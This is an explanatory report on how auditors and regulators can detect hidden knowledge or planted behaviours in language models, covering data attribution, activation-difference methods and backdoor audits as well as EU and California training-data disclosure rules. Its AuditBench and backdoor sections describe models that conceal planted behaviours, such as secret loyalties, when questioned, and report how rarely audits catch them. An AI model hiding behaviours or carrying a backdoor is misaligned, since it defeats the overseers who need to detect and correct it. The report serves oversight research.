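When no single hint matters much, an auditor can test many at once. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) does this for grammar. For each grammatical rule, the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't show the rule directly, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. For comparison, they separately removed other groups of the same size, including random sentences of similar length and word frequency. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, who review the work, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

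This is some of the best evidence that attribution can find implicit evidence. The scores only had to be right on average, so no single sentence had to stand out. But the researchers already knew which rule they were looking for, had sentences to test it, and used models small enough to retrain.

Other methods could also work with groups. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust a model to make its own output more or less probable, then measure how its loss on the training data changes. An auditor can add up these changes for a sentence, a document or a whole source. *STRIDE* (2026) estimates individual contributions from the effects of changing subsets of the data, in models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. It relies on sparse recovery, which works best when a few items account for most of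 an effect, so it seems poorly suited to 5,000 equal hints.

Sometimes an output contains an obvious sign of where it came from. In *No Second Run* (2026), AI agents noticed three odd patterns in a model's replies to greetings and common questions. They searched the training data for matching text, then traced it back through six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. Each pattern came from a different defect. This method works for repeated templates and stray configuration files, but a latent fact leaves no matching text to search for.

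### Asking the model

The simplest way to audit a model is to ask it questions. The models finetuned on distances could name their hidden cities about half the time, but the researchers already knew that City 50337 existed. An auditor who had never heard of the label would be unlikely to ask about it. A correct answer could also be a lucky guess, so the auditor should compare it with answers about labels that weren't in the training data. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can also help, since they revealed the bias of a coin even when a single reply was unreliable.

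A model's answers may also hide what it has learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models built to test auditors. Each has a hidden behaviour, one of 14, that it does not disclose when asked directly, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model under test, so indirect questioning worked better than more technical methods.

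The agent found behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, which is mildly encouraging for finding knowledge learned from documents. But the researchers had planted these behaviours, each from a short list of types they had chosen.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the auditor has a copy of the model from before finetuning, the differences may show what to ask about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that needs neither the finetuning data nor a guess about its subject. It runs 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both models and looks at the internal state h in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, it computes

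δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(finetuned model) − hⱼ(original model)].

The passages were unrelated to the finetuning, but the average differences still contained clear signs of its subject. The researchers translated these differences into related words and also used them as steering vectors to exaggerate the effect. For one model, which had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

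The researchers tested the method on 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question the models. Compared with agents that could only ask questions, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

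However, the examples in these finetuning sets all covered much the same subject, so they consistently pushed the model in one direction. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended subject less well. Knowledge scattered through a pretraining corpus is mixed with far more unrelated text than was used here.

Other methods compare the two models' logits or internal states. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token. It finds the tokens whose scores finetuning raised most across many texts, and can sort them into clusters in case the model learned several separate things. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a tool trained to describe one internal state in words can also describe the difference between two.

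*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on that lets a newly finetuned model describe what finetuning changed. The add-on is trained on many sets of weight changes whose effects are known. In small demonstrations, models with the add-on reported hidden behaviours and summarised knowledge from the finetuning data. The summaries are close to what an overseer would want, because the overseer doesn't have to guess the subject first.

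Two training runs with the same recipe also produce somewhat different models, so not every difference is meaningful. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) counts a change only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

### Knowledge from pretraining

A model's weights are random before pretraining, so an auditor can't usefully compare the finished model with the untrained one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes comparisons between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points during pretraining. But between two checkpoints the model learns about every subject in the corpus, and the auditor would have to pick out one unwanted fact from all those changes.

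Some techniques need only one model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares five interpretability techniques, four of which can work with or without a "before" model. One of these four is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Another is the logit lens, which turns the state at each layer into likely words. The auditor still has to choose a text to run through the model, and if the text doesn't bring up the hidden knowledge, the internal states may contain no sign of it.

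*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) finetunes the model on examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a limited number of parameters, and judges from how the model learns whether the behaviour was already there. In Imran and colleagues' experiment with Axolotl, a model that had read about a habit picked it up faster, which hints at why this might work. The auditor needs examples of the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it.

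| Method | What the auditor needs | Can it find knowledge from pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Data attribution | An output, the weights and the training data | Yes, but usually from a sample of the data |
| Questioning | A relevant question | Yes |
| Comparing internal states, logits or weights | An earlier version of the model | Only by comparing checkpoints |
| Activation oracles and the logit lens | A text that brings up the knowledge | Possibly |
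| Limited-parameter finetuning | Examples of the suspected behaviour | Possibly |

Access to the weights may matter less than this table suggests. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) compares language models auditing small networks that make clinical predictions. Some can see the weights and use a calculator, while others have the calculator but see only the networks' predictions. The paper attributes the auditors' success to being able to compute rather than to seeing the weights. But a large language model has far more possible inputs than these small networks, so experiments alone can cover much less of its behaviour.

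### What a failed search is worth

Auditors can usually check a positive finding. If attribution traces an answer to a group of documents, they can train a smaller model without those documents and see whether the answer disappears. If an audit suggests that a model can describe a hazardous procedure, an expert can prompt the model for it and check the reply.

When a search finds nothing, its value depends on how often it would have found something that was there. Let s be the share of affected models that an audit flags, and r the share of unaffected models that it flags by mistake. After an audit with no finding, the odds that the model is affected become

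odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − r).

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives figures for s and r. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. In one test, a language model judged each model in isolation and flagged 2 of 17 models with backdoors and none of 21 clean ones. It often noticed the changed output, but didn't call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger. If a model has a 10 percent chance of having a backdoor before such an audit, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 9 percent.

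The paper also cites a stronger auditing agent, which had the finetuning data and could query both the original and finetuned models. It flagged 56.2 percent of its audits of harmful finetunes, at a threshold that gave a 1 percent false alarm rate. If a finetune has a 10 percent chance of being harmful before the audit, that chance falls to about 5 percent when the agent doesn't flag it.

These rates come from behaviours that researchers planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* finds that the way researchers train such test models strongly affects how easy they are to interpret, so the rates may not carry over to knowledge a model picked up by itself. An audit also covers only some subjects. If the agent asks about a fifth of the places where hazardous knowledge could be, and catches 56.2 percent of what is there, s is only about 11 percent. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is again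 about 9 percent.

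## What training-data rules and disclosures can show overseers

Most overseers can't run these audits because they don't have the model's weights or its training data. They depend on what developers disclose, some of which is about the data. If a company says it removed a subject from the training data, an overseer may conclude that the model learned nothing about it.

*Position* (2026), a paper about how safety techniques could help censors, makes a strong version of this inference, claiming that a model can't generate information absent from its pretraining data unless someone explicitly teaches the model that information later or supplies it in the prompt. If "absent" means that no document states the information, the claim has counterexamples. GPT-3.5 named cities that its training documents described only by distance and direction, and an AI system disproved Erdős's conjecture although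 nobody had written the disproof down. The claim is much more plausible if information also counts as present when the documents jointly imply it, but then a developer can't certify that something is absent without knowing everything the corpus implies.

### What developers say about filtering

In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 190 pages for its model Claude Opus 5, with one paragraph on where the training data came from. The company used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, and it applied "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The paragraph doesn't specify whether the classifiers were used to detect weapons knowledge, spam, bad writing or something else.

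The card also lists Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse, including real-time classifiers, a bug bounty programme, and security against theft of the weights. It doesn't list data filtering, though Anthropic may still do it, since Chen and colleagues tested it there in 2025. But as a precaution, the company treats Opus 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known types of weapon, so it isn't relying on filtering to have kept that knowledge out of the model.

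The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described its members' practices in more general terms. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists data filtering among the common ways to limit what a model knows, with a caution about how effective they are. According to its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), all member companies have published frameworks that describe how they will manage risks once tests suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. That order works for safeguards such as monitoring, which a company can add to a finished model, but not for pretraining filters, which it has to choose before there is a model to test.

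*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, lists pretraining data filtering as one of five current safeguards. The others are post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and tests before release. It describes the tests as informing other decisions, such as whether to release a model and how to design its safeguards. A company's statement that it filtered its data can't inform those decisions in the same way unless it includes results.

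Filtering matters most for open-weight models, yet O'Brien reports having seen little about it from open-source developers. Even a detailed description of the data may not show whether a developer filtered out hazardous material. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion "curated" tokens. The introduction presents curation as a way to keep valuable science, mathematics and code. This kind of curation could increase a model's hazardous knowledge, so the word "curated" alone is not evidence of a safety filter.

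How much reassurance a disclosed filter should provide also depends on what it removes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is optimistic that changes to pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* is more cautious about propensities such as toxicity, where filtering hasn't produced the durable safeguards it has when used to remove whole technical fields. An overseer should therefore give more weight to a developer's claim to have removed virology than to a claim to have removed rude or manipulative text. Even for virology, Tse and colleagues point out that researchers haven't yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

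### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The notice also mentions data protection, cultural diversity and competition. Its closest reference to safety is a stated hope that researchers will be able to study risks associated with the data.

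The summary covers every stage of training. A developer has to name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much text they supplied. Small companies can list fewer. The developer must also disclose whether it trained on its users' data and which AI models generated synthetic data. It doesn't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources.

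Such a summary shows where a model could have learned something. If a medical publisher's website is on the list, the model was probably trained on some medical text. The website's absence shows little, because the list omits nine domains in ten and other sites may carry the same text. The list is even less useful for knowledge that is spread across documents. Swanson's papers on fish oil and on Raynaud's disease might all have come from one medical database, and the list would look the same if a filter had removed one of the two groups.

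Small datasets can also matter more than their size suggests. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer uses. A developer that uses 10 trillion tokens of public text can therefore describe a dataset of 300 billion tokens in general terms without naming it. That is nearly 1,000 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their filtered models on hazardous biology.

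The summary may show almost nothing about a safety filter. Developers report the total amount of text as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Reflection, which has 23.8 trillion tokens, could delete more than half of them and still report the same range. The form has a field for measures against illegal content, such as terrorist material, but most text about biology is legal, so a filter that removes it may not appear there. A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to choosing that part, which might reveal a filter. The form has no field for the share of unwanted documents that the filter caught.

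The questions about synthetic data are probably more useful to a safety auditor, because some subliminal learning happens only between models that share a base model. The form requires developers to name any publicly available model that generated training text for the new model, and any existing model they modified to make it. An auditor could use these answers to spot when the new model shares a base model with the one that generated its training text, then test it for that model's known faults. Developers have to give only some general information about unreleased models, so a shared base model may stay hidden.

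Few developers had published a summary of their training content by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries that January and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 points, such as whether an answer was complete and easy to understand. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33 percent. Its answer to one question about the data was only that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

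The large companies were not necessarily breaking the law, since they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the data. A summary can therefore comply fully with the law and reveal very little about what the model has learned.

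### Other rules about data

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. The documentation must cover how they curated their data, including any cleaning and filtering, so it is a more promising source for a safety regulator than the public summary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. For the most advanced models, the code gives filtering and cleaning of training data as one example of a safety measure, but signatories can choose others.

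California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect in January 2026. As passed in 2024, it requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including several items on copyright, licences and personal information. Developers also have to disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. That could reveal that a developer used a safety filter, but the law doesn't require developers to report how well the filter worked.

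### A certificate that a subject is gone

A developer could go further than any of these rules require and certify that it removed every document about a hazardous subject from its pretraining data. In practice, it can know only that it removed every document its filter flagged. An assessor might start checking the certificate by reading a random sample of the remaining documents.

If a share p of the remaining documents is about the subject, the chance that n random documents include none of them is

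(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if an assessor reads 3,000 documents and finds nothing, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that p is below 0.1 percent. In a corpus of 375 million documents, which is about what the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* left, that still allows 375,000 documents about the subject. To show that fewer than 1,000 remain, the assessor would have to read about 1.1 million documents without finding one. At a minute each, that is more than nine years of full-time work. A language model could read them much faster, but then the assessor would have to measure the language model's errors.

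It is easier to test the filter. Let R be the number of documents it removed, q the share of those that really were about the subject, and r the share of all documents about the subject that it caught. The number it missed is then

R · q · (1 − r) / r.

The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million documents. Suppose one in ten of those was really about the subject, and the filter caught 98 percent of all documents about it. The filter would have missed about 71,000, and more than half the time, a random sample of 3,000 of the remaining documents would contain none of them. If the filter caught only 90 percent, it would have missed about 389,000.

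To estimate r, the assessor can run known documents about the subject through the filter and count how many it flags. These documents need to resemble those in the corpus, unlike the synthetic ones that Chen and colleagues used.

Even if the certificate is accurate, it supports only some of the claims that an overseer might draw from it:

| Claim | Does it follow? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
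| Fewer documents state facts about the subject | Yes | The filter's error rates on realistic documents |
| Relearning the subject costs more | Usually, but the certificate doesn't show how much | Finetuning attacks on this model, and the price of the data |
| The model can't answer questions about the subject | No | Tests of the final model with its safeguards off |
| The model can't work out the missing facts | No | Hard questions, with room for long written reasoning |
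| The model can't use information that a user supplies | No | Tests with documents in the prompt and with search tools |
| Training had no side effects | No | Tests of the model's behaviour on other subjects |

Relearning may take little extra effort, as it did for the protein models. The certificate also covers only pretraining. The developer may later finetune the model on scientific problems, or on text from an older model trained on everything the filter removed. To support a claim about the finished model, the certificate would have to cover every later dataset, including text the model generated during reinforcement learning.

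A low test score could mean that the filter worked well or that the model would have done poorly on the subject anyway, and it is hard to tell which without an unfiltered model for comparison. Chen and colleagues trained one, so they could tell that their filter had made a difference. A company is unlikely to train a second frontier model for comparison, though it could train a pair of small ones, one with the filter and one without. Overseers may not care why a particular model scores low, but they will care when the company proposes to rely on the same filter for a larger model.

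### What an assessor would need to see

An outside assessor could gather much of this evidence, depending on what the developer shares. A summary is the easiest to share and can be useful before training starts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies describe their pretraining data in advance, publicly or to trusted parties such as their home government. The description could include how much biological sequence data they plan to use and how they guard against data poisoning. Sequence data suits this kind of disclosure because public databases record which organism a protein comes from. This makes a claim to have removed all viral proteins much easier to define and check than a claim to have removed everything that helps with virology.

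An assessor who has the corpus can search for statements that the filter missed, or check whether a whole dataset leans towards a suspected trait. An assessor who also has the model can use data attribution, which should help overseers study how harmful behaviours arise, according to the Singapore Consensus. But in each case the assessor has to know what to look for.

Access to the filter is less demanding, because the assessor can run test documents through it without seeing the developer's data. Some test documents could contain only hints, to show how much implicit evidence gets through. The assessor could also check whether the filter removes things it shouldn't, such as political criticism, which is the kind of misuse that *Position* warns about. The removed documents are more sensitive because they are the collection an attacker would need to retrain the model. A developer therefore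 has good reason to publish the filter's error rates but show the documents only to a few trusted people.

Nothing else in the list can replace access to the model. Ordinary users see a version with safeguards, so when it refuses to answer, they can't tell whether it has the knowledge. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5 without any safeguards, which would let an assessor distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. The assessor would also need to be able to finetune the model to measure how much training it takes to relearn information.

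Snapshots of a model saved during training can show when an ability appeared. Anthropic takes such snapshots and tests several of them for dangerous abilities. If a snapshot from the end of pretraining scores at chance on a subject but the final model scores higher, later training probably supplied the knowledge. But that training may only have made the model better at answering questions, so the assessor should finetune the snapshot to answer questions on harmless subjects and test it again. Comparing snapshots of Opus 4.7 from before and after its business training would also have been a better test of that training's side effects than comparing Opus 4.7 with the next model.

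An assessor checking a claim that a model lacks knowledge of some subject would probably learn more from the filter and a version of the model without safeguards than from the whole corpus, and the developer would have to reveal less. The assessor could test that version directly for the knowledge, then use the filter's error rates to judge whether any knowledge found is likely to have come from documents the filter missed.

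Regulators' rights to such access vary. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the country's rules. Without a legal right of access, an assessor needs the company's agreement. GovAI favours embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company, for risks that depend on its internal systems and practices. Pretraining filtering is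 one such practice, and an embedded assessor could examine the filter before the company starts a training run that would be expensive to repeat.
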